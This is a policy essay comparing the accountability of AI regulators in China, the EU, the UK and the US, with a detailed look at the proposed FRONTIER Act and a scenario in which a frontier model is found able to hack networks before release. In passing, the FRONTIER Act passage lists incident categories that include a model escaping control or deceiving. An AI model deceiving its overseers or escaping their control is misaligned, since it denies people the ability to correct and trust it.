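The party can punish CAC officials severely, including the agency's head. Lu Wei, the CAC's first director, lost his post in 2016, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison in 2019 for taking bribes worth 32 million yuan. The party's discipline commission had also accused him of deceiving the leadership. But the party decides when to investigate and what to disclose, and punishing an official does not help a company whose chatbot the CAC has wrongly held back.

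The CAC also has financial ties to the industry. As Rogier Creemers told Kuo, it oversees the China Internet Investment Fund, which takes "golden shares" (small stakes that carry special rights) in major digital businesses. A regulator with an interest in a company could go easy on it or favour it over a competitor, and outsiders would struggle to notice without published budgets and reasons for decisions.

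### The AI Office inside a political Commission

The EU's treaties require the European Commission to give reasons for its legal acts. Before the Commission fines a model provider under the AI Act, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it reply. The provider can then go to the General Court in Luxembourg, and from there to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel an unlawful order to withdraw a model, and they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

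The EU's courts have ruled against the Commission. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the supervisory fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok under the Digital Services Act, because the Commission had set out its method of calculating them in the wrong kind of legal act. The court kept the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

An appeal can take more than a decade. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position, and the Court of Justice did not confirm that the fine was cancelled until October 2024. A company can ask the judges to suspend an order during the appeal. If they refuse, a developer could win its case long after the model in question has become obsolete.

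The public can request documents from the Commission and sue if it refuses. In May 2025 The New York Times won such a case over text messages between the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of Pfizer. The court held that the Commission had not plausibly explained why it didn't have them. But the AI Act protects trade secrets, so researchers may never see the most useful parts of a model evaluation.

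The AI Office's budget and staff are part of a larger Commission department. The European Parliament votes on the EU budget and the European Court of Auditors examines the spending, but figures for the office itself are harder to find than those for a separate agency. The best recent staff numbers came from officials who spoke to journalists.

Members of the European Parliament can question the responsible commissioner, hold hearings and publish reports, but they cannot dismiss the head of the AI Office. Their strongest power is a vote of no confidence in the entire Commission, which needs two-thirds of the votes cast. A motion in July 2025 failed by 360 votes to 175. No such motion has passed, although the Commission resigned in 1999 when it expected to lose one.

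A more basic objection is that the AI Office answers to politicians in the Commission, which also proposes laws, promotes European industry and negotiates trade with the US, where most of the leading developers are based. In September 2025 the Commission postponed a competition fine against Google after its trade commissioner raised concerns about tariff talks, Reuters reported. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine within days, but the AI Office could face the same pressure over a frontier model.

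The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but it did not create a comparable separate authority for frontier models. An independent EU agency would be better protected from pressure in trade negotiations. However, the commissioners, whom Parliament can question and vote out, would have less control over it.

### Ofcom, the tribunal and the minister

Ofcom publishes its investigations, its reasons for major rules and details of its penalties. Its annual report and accounts go to Parliament, and it must answer freedom of information requests. This openness matters. In February 2026, for example, Ofcom said publicly that it could not investigate the separate Grok service, and ministers promised that same month to change the law.

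A company can appeal against an Online Safety Act penalty to the Upper Tribunal, a senior court. The tribunal applies the principles of judicial review, which means it considers whether Ofcom followed the law, acted fairly and reached a rational decision. It does not normally decide the case afresh. If Ofcom's decision fails this review, the tribunal can cancel it and send it back to Ofcom.

Appeals against the Information Commissioner's Office go further, because a tribunal can reconsider the facts. The office fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year, ruling that the company's work for foreign governments was outside the office's jurisdiction. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal disagreed and sent the case back. Both tribunals explained publicly how far British data law extends, guidance of a kind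 that Chinese companies did not get from the DiDi case.

Parliamentary committees question Ofcom's leaders, who have had to explain, for instance, why urgent action through the courts is slow. But ministers have more direct influence. The technology secretary appoints Ofcom's chair and can set strategic priorities that Ofcom must consider. The minister can also direct Ofcom to change a draft code for exceptional reasons, such as national security. In November 2025 the then technology secretary, Liz Kendall, publicly criticised Ofcom for delays and warned that it risked losing public trust.

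Ministers can control the AI Security Institute more easily because it is part of their department. The institute makes no binding decisions that a developer could appeal, but its findings can affect a company's reputation. Parliament would have to hold the minister responsible for those findings.

### American agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

US agencies do well on the first three tests. An agency that makes a binding rule normally has to publish a draft, consider comments and explain the final version. Courts can overturn decisions that are arbitrary or go beyond the law, and in 2024 they stopped deferring to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes. The Justice Department's *Agency Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report Data Published on FOIA.gov* records that every agency subject to the Freedom of Information Act completed its disclosure report for 2025. Horsley could not find an equivalent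 report for the CAC.

The dispute is over who should control the agencies. The FTC has five seats, and a 1914 law let the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them did not fit his priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down that limit in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), with six of the nine justices siding with the president.

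Both sides based their arguments on accountability. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that voters can hold a president responsible for the executive branch only if he can remove the people who run it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the three dissenters that some decisions should also depend on expertise and the public good, not on whom officeholders dislike or owe a favour.

Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but gave the dissenters some support. Agencies like the FTC make rules, bring cases and judge some of them, and the president now controls all three powers. Gorsuch wrote that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing". Congress could pass a law to take some of the powers back, but the president could veto it, so Congress might need a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Gorsuch wants the courts to limit these powers instead.

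Two days after the ruling, the FTC proposed a policy statement that federal consumer law can override conflicting state rules on AI (Axios, *What the Supreme Court's decision means for the FTC*, 2026). Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, notes that the statement closely follows the White House's AI agenda, even though the FTC concedes that its founding law does not expressly provide for preemption. The ruling was not the only cause, since in December 2025 Trump had asked the FTC to address the issue, when it already had no Democratic members. But the ruling removed the legal protection that a future commissioner could have relied on to refuse such a request.

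The Supreme Court left open whether the Federal Reserve is an exception, and Fed governor Lisa Cook kept her seat for now, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The possible exception rests on the central bank's particular history, which a new AI agency would not share. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) therefore concludes that Congress can no longer create the independent federal AI regulator that many people had proposed.

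US courts can block government action against an AI company, as they did in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. In February 2026, Anthropic refused some of the department's contract terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named the company a supply chain risk, a label normally kept for foreign entities, and announced that military contractors could not do business with it. A federal court blocked these measures.

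In June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone. It said that the order did not explain the security concern. This time the company had much less scope to challenge the government in court, because the 2018 export control law exempts most such decisions from ordinary judicial review. The government may have had a good reason, since the models could help attackers, but the public could not check it. The order offered less than most US regulation does in published reasons and opportunities to appeal, and was fairly similar to the DiDi case in both respects.

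Wilf-Townsend would add independent auditors whose leaders government officials could not fire. Their tests could help the public judge the government's claims. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first state law requiring yearly outside audits of frontier developers. Auditors need supervision too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and her colleagues found that auditors chosen and paid by the factories they inspected systematically under-reported pollution. When the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a common fund and checked more closely, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell.

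### When several bodies share the blame

Roberts's opinion quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Critics of divided AI oversight similarly argue that if a model causes a disaster, each regulator can say that another should have acted.

The Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in June 2017, supports the case for a single regulator. The public inquiry found that several government departments and other bodies shared responsibility for building safety, and it recommended one construction regulator that would answer to one minister. The inquiry identified many individual failures, but its final report came more than seven years after the fire.

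China has had the same problem despite its lead regulator. The Cybersecurity Law put the CAC in charge of coordination in 2017. That December, inspectors for the National People's Congress reported that agencies still had unclear responsibilities and passed cases to one another, and that the CAC was struggling to coordinate them. Creemers told Kuo that the CAC and the police ministry fought for years over data protection, so few regulations came out. Lawmakers had to clarify the division of work in the data laws of 2021.

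Even when oversight is divided, it can be clear which regulator failed. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the US had several banking regulators. One of them, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had supervised Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, and the parent company of the insurer AIG. Congress was able to abolish the office in its 2010 reform because the law had given it specific companies to supervise, and its record could be compared with those of the other regulators.

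The Grok case was similar in that Ofcom could state exactly which service it had no power to investigate, so it was clear that Parliament had to act. Responsibility is much harder to trace when no law assigns the task. If a frontier model helped someone shut down an American power grid, CAISI could correctly say that it tests models only by agreement, and the FTC could correctly say that it polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Responsibility would lie with Congress, whose members could each blame the others.

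Divided AI oversight can therefore be accountable if the law assigns each danger to a named body and that body must publish what it did. Having a single regulator makes it easier to assign responsibility but does nothing to make the regulator publish its actions, as the CAC's handling of DiDi shows.

### Criticising a regulator that controls speech

All four tests depend on people being free to use the answers. A published budget is of little use if nobody may write that the money was wasted. The CAC licenses online news services and keeps the list of outlets that other websites may republish. In October 2021 it dropped Caixin, a magazine known for investigative business reporting, from that list. An office with these powers can make a critical report much harder to find without having to answer it.

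AI extends this power because a chatbot gives no sign that it has left out a fact, whereas the author of a deleted post notices the deletion. One change to a popular model also affects all its users at once. China's filing standard bans output that harms the nation's image, which could cover criticism of a state regulator. Companies write their own lists of blocked words, so a user can't tell whether the CAC required an omission or a cautious company chose it, and the CAC can truthfully deny ordering the omissions that companies chose.

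Some evidence suggests that political control affects Chinese models' answers. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. CAISI belongs to a rival government and did not specifically test criticism of the CAC, so its report supports only the general point about political control.

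In the US, the First Amendment would make a filing system for opinions very hard to defend. The Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that a state film censor had to go to court promptly and prove that a film was unprotected, rather than leave the filmmaker to sue. In 2024 it said governments may not impose their own idea of ideological balance by interfering with how platforms select speech. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they are.

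The same protection covers a regulator's critics. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the FTC's demand for documents from Media Matters, which had reported on extremist content on X, because the demand was probably retaliation for that reporting. The judge did so even though the FTC was already under the president's effective control.

European law allows more restrictions on speech, provided they are lawful, necessary and proportionate. Ofcom can fine a platform for failing to deal with illegal content, but the Online Safety Act exempts recognised news publishers' own journalism. Newspapers need nothing from Ofcom, so they can criticise it as often as they like.

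Strong speech rights can also limit oversight. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because the reports would have forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. AI developers may try the same argument against laws that require them to publish safety policies. The argument should be weaker there, since a company can report whether its model can break into a network without giving a political opinion.

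## What democracies could adopt and what depends on party rule

Courts in most democracies would reject a filing test that bans output harmful to the nation's image. Yet much of what the CAC does has little to do with controlling opinions. It registers models before release, writes narrow rules for one technology at a time, gives companies one office to deal with, and can suspend a service immediately. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains a version of each practice, adapted to a country with courts and elections. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July.

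### A register before release

China's filing process tells officials which chatbots are coming, who is responsible for them and how they behave without filters. A regulator can collect such information without party rule, and it could ask about a model's hacking ability instead of how it describes national heroes.

The EU already requires a provider to notify the Commission when a model's training passes the AI Act's computing threshold. The FRONTIER Act would register developers rather than individual models. A large developer would have to file a statement naming the company, its main owners and three contacts for officials before it could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The Commerce Department would publish a list of registered developers and require a new statement every year. An unregistered developer would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is trivial for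 a large developer, which must have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years to qualify as one. A developer would also have to publish the results of its tests for catastrophic risk by the day it released a new model.

The bill gives no official the power to reject a registration, but the CAC can withhold a filing number indefinitely without issuing a refusal. The CAC's power to do this depends on party rule, because it works only if companies can't get a court to order a decision.

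US courts also presume that a prior restraint, a government ban on expression before publication, is unconstitutional. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though it added that judges should consider what the code can do. Courts have not settled how this applies to a model's weights. A test of a model's hacking ability should be easier to defend than a test of its political answers, especially if officials face a deadline, give reasons and allow an appeal.

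### Narrow rules

The CAC regulates deepfakes, chatbots and companions separately, so it can respond to a new product without reopening its other rules. Democracies can do this too. California passed a law on companion chatbots alone, and Ofcom can revise one code of practice at a time. Democracies can't copy the CAC's freedom from a legislature that might vote against it, but they can gain some of the same speed by delegating the details to regulators.

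The FRONTIER Act would give a new Commerce official, the under secretary for AI security, 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety policies, and require a review every year. The official would have to publish drafts and consider comments, as other American agencies do. The Supreme Court also expects Congress to clearly authorise agency rules of vast economic or political significance, so a law that simply told an agency to make AI safe would be easy to challenge in court.

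Congress can also delegate too little. The bill sets the computing threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations and lets the under secretary raise it but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them, whereas the CAC could amend its own rule.

Narrow rules suit products better than frontier models. A rule on AI companions need not cover video generators, but one frontier model may power a companion, a coding tool and a search engine, so rules about its dangerous abilities have to apply to the model itself.

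### One office for companies

A Chinese chatbot company can deal mainly with the CAC. Democracies can offer companies something similar through ordinary administration. For a year from April 2024, the four members of the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum ran a pilot service that let a company put one question to all of them and get a joint answer.

The FRONTIER Act would create a single office for incident reports without making it the only enforcer. A developer would report a serious incident once, to the under secretary. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the same reports, and could sue for up to $1 million for each day a violation continued. If the federal attorney general also sued, the state's case would have to wait.

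Making participation in a shared office voluntary for the states respects the American division of powers, because Congress can override state rules but cannot order state officials to administer federal ones. A shared office would simplify reporting but would not end disagreements about enforcement, because no American official could overrule a state's attorney general as China's party commission can, in principle, overrule a ministry.

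### Suspending a service at once

The CAC limited further harm by halting new sign-ups at DiDi while it investigated the company. Italy's data protection authority took a similar step in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. The authority relied on general privacy law and did not have to judge the chatbot's opinions.

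The US export order against Anthropic in June 2026 went further, applying even to the company's own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The head of the export control bureau later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls after 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

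A democracy can therefore suspend an AI service as abruptly as China can, and with as little explanation. The difference is that the US decision soon faced public scrutiny. The Harvard Law Review recounts that Bloomberg published the secret letter four days after the department sent it. Two days later, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, questioned this new use of the law.

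Emergency orders can be compatible with due process, the right to a fair procedure. In 1981 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials close a dangerous mine immediately, as long as they heard the owner promptly afterwards. In 2014 the EU's top court upheld the European markets authority's power to restrict short selling (bets that a share price will fall) in emergencies, because the law closely defined when the authority could act.

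The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to tell the company what the danger was, notify Congress within three days and lift the suspension once the danger had passed. No one in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of such a risk in any other way. But the government could still try export controls if it cited a different reason. The bill might not have prevented the June order, since officials reportedly feared then that foreign military intelligence would get hold of the models.

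### Three designs and their sponsors

Legislators and campaigners disagree about who should hold such powers over frontier models. Some want a single agency to test models and control their release. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers to have the Energy Department test their most powerful models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Companies that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. Legisletter's *S. 2938* records no progress on the bill since it went to a Senate committee in September 2025. In the UK, the campaign group ControlAI wants the AI Security Institute to license developers whose models exceed certain thresholds for computing power and general intelligence.

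The Trump administration and the British government prefer coordination among existing bodies. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing before release. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency, NIST and others until 1 August to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

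On 6 December, the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law to slow frontier AI, warning that it could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). A year earlier, LabourList had published a complaint that the government had yet to introduce the frontier bill in Labour's manifesto (*AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). Existing regulators may struggle to fill the gap. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that these regulators were short of resources and powers, and that education regulators had no explicit remit over technology in schools.

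Yet in October the government proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament agrees, British testers will no longer depend entirely on developers' consent.

Others want **a central technical body** for models, with sector regulators overseeing uses, much as in the EU. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes making the AI Security Institute independent without giving it regulatory powers. In the US, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in law, under a director appointed by the commerce secretary,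 according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). CAISI would write voluntary standards, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), but the draft would also give frontier developers legal duties on transparency, incident reporting and outside verification. The House Science Committee (2026) drafted its own text that month for a similar centre in the Commerce Department.

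The draft's most disputed clause would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it preempts state law.

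The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would preempt state law more narrowly but without the three-year limit. States could not impose new duties on developers for safety disclosures, outside audits or incident reports, but could still regulate how businesses use AI and protect children from it. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsor's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws among those the bill would override. The bill does not mention CAISI and gives the central role to the new under secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that this official, unlike the department's other under secretaries, would not need Senate confirmation.

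The House referred the bill to two committees (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

### A dangerous ability found days before release

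Suppose one of the largest American developers plans to release a model on Friday, and on the Monday before, its testers find that the model can break into well-defended company networks without human help. The table compares a licensing law of the kind ControlAI proposes, current federal practice and the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the central-body design but adds a power to stop a release.

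| Question | Single licensing agency | Coordinated existing bodies | Central body for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it before release? | The agency, through the licence application | CAISI and security agencies, if the developer tells them | The developer's outside verifier, which must alert the commerce secretary to an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who tests the model? | The agency | CAISI and security agencies, by agreement | A verifier licensed by the Commerce Department |
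| Who can stop the release? | The agency, by withholding a licence | The commerce secretary, through export controls | The commerce secretary, by emergency order |
| How long can it last? | Until the agency decides or a legal deadline passes | No fixed limit; 18 days in June | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Who hears the appeal? | A court, if the licensing law provides for one | Mainly the Commerce Department; courts have little power | The Commerce Department, then the federal courts |

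A licence is the surest way to prevent Friday's release, since the developer cannot go ahead until the agency agrees. But how well it works depends on how quickly the agency can test. Under OpenAI's plan for compulsory CAISI tests, a developer could release its model if CAISI did not finish in time, and CAISI could not block the release in any case. The Institute for Security and Technology, which reviewed the plan, warned that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Without a deadline, though, officials could stall a company for months, as the CAC can. A law could set a deadline and let the agency extend it if it gave written reasons that the developer could challenge in court.

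Under current practice, the developer has no clear duty to tell the federal government on Monday. California's law requires developers to report critical incidents, but finding an ability in a test does not count as a critical incident. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the developer must publish its risk assessment results before release. It could do so as late as Friday morning. If it tells the government sooner, officials can test the model and may still change their minds later, as they apparently did over Fable 5. Officials then allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 again to a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* called this the start of a regime in which the government controls releases.

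The FRONTIER Act has the same gap. Its 72-hour reporting duty covers stolen weights, actual harm, loss of control and certain kinds of deception by a model. It would probably have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face, which California's law may not have. But it does not cover the discovery of a dangerous ability, so officials might first learn of this one from the report that accompanies the launch.

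The bill's main safeguard is an outside verifier, which developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. An employee could warn officials sooner through a confidential channel, but *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the bill omits the June draft's whistleblower protections.

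If the warning arrived on Thursday, the secretary could issue a provisional order that day, and could skip hearing the company first if the danger was too urgent to wait. The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary, or an officer the secretary chose, would then have 30 days to decide whether the evidence was adequate. If both sides used all their time, the decision would come on day 40. The provisional order would expire on day 45 unless a final order had replaced it.

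The company could go to court only after a final order, except to bring constitutional claims. The federal district court in Washington would have to set a timetable within 10 days, and the order would normally stay in force while the judge considered the case. The company could therefore wait more than six weeks for an independent judge to examine the evidence. An order as short as June's could expire without any judge reviewing it. ARI's plan, with its 72-hour limit on emergency halts, would involve a judge much sooner.

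Legislators could fix the reporting gap in all three designs by requiring developers who find that a model's ability crosses their own danger threshold to report it within a day. Officials would then have most of the week to test the model.

### Would a new agency entrench large firms?

Large developers can afford lawyers and auditors that smaller competitors can't, and they can lobby the officials who write the rules. A House of Lords committee warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture as companies competed to dominate the market, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. Licensing could increase that risk by letting established companies help decide what a newcomer must prove.

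The FRONTIER Act addresses much of this by exempting smaller companies from its most expensive duties. A developer with revenue of $50 million or less over three years, or AI spending below $1 billion, would not have to register, publish a safety policy or pay for an audit. It would still have to report incidents and publish test results if its model passed the computing threshold. But only a company above both limits counts as large, so an independent laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold almost nothing would also be exempt from the heavier duties, even if it used a very dangerous model internally.

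The CAC has accepted more than 1,200 generative AI services, so requiring approval before launch has not left China's market to a handful of companies. This offers democracies only limited reassurance, because an unknown number of small firms may have given up, and an approval process that checks for dangerous abilities would need harder tests than the CAC's.

The supply of verifiers could also limit competition. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that an independent private market for verification does not yet exist, so the government should do the checking at first and must always be able to act if private verifiers fail. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers from the start, but it would have Congress's auditors report each year on how many there are and how independent they seem.

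### Would it come too late?

If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 January 2027, officials would have until the end of June to write the first rules. Registration and safety policies would become compulsory in January 2028. The largest developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the Commerce Department licensed the first one able to do the work, so their first assessments might not begin until mid-2028 or later. Passing a law could take much longer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often been significant obstacles to legislation.

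But the bill's emergency power would have no waiting period, and the commerce secretary already has a department that includes CAISI's testers. Hawley and Blumenthal would also use an existing department, giving it 90 days to set up its testing programme. To avoid delay, legislators can first give urgent powers to an existing body, then build up the specialist office there over time.

Reynolds objects that acting at all could be counterproductive. The most advanced models come from the US and, after a delay, from China, and he told the BBC that no one country could solve the problem with its own law (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He is probably right that Britain could not slow global development by itself. But a decision in Washington cut off Britain's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, even though Britain had not passed any law. A duty to report dangerous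 abilities and allow testing would also burden developers much less than a slowdown. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already accepted comparable duties by signing the EU's code of practice.
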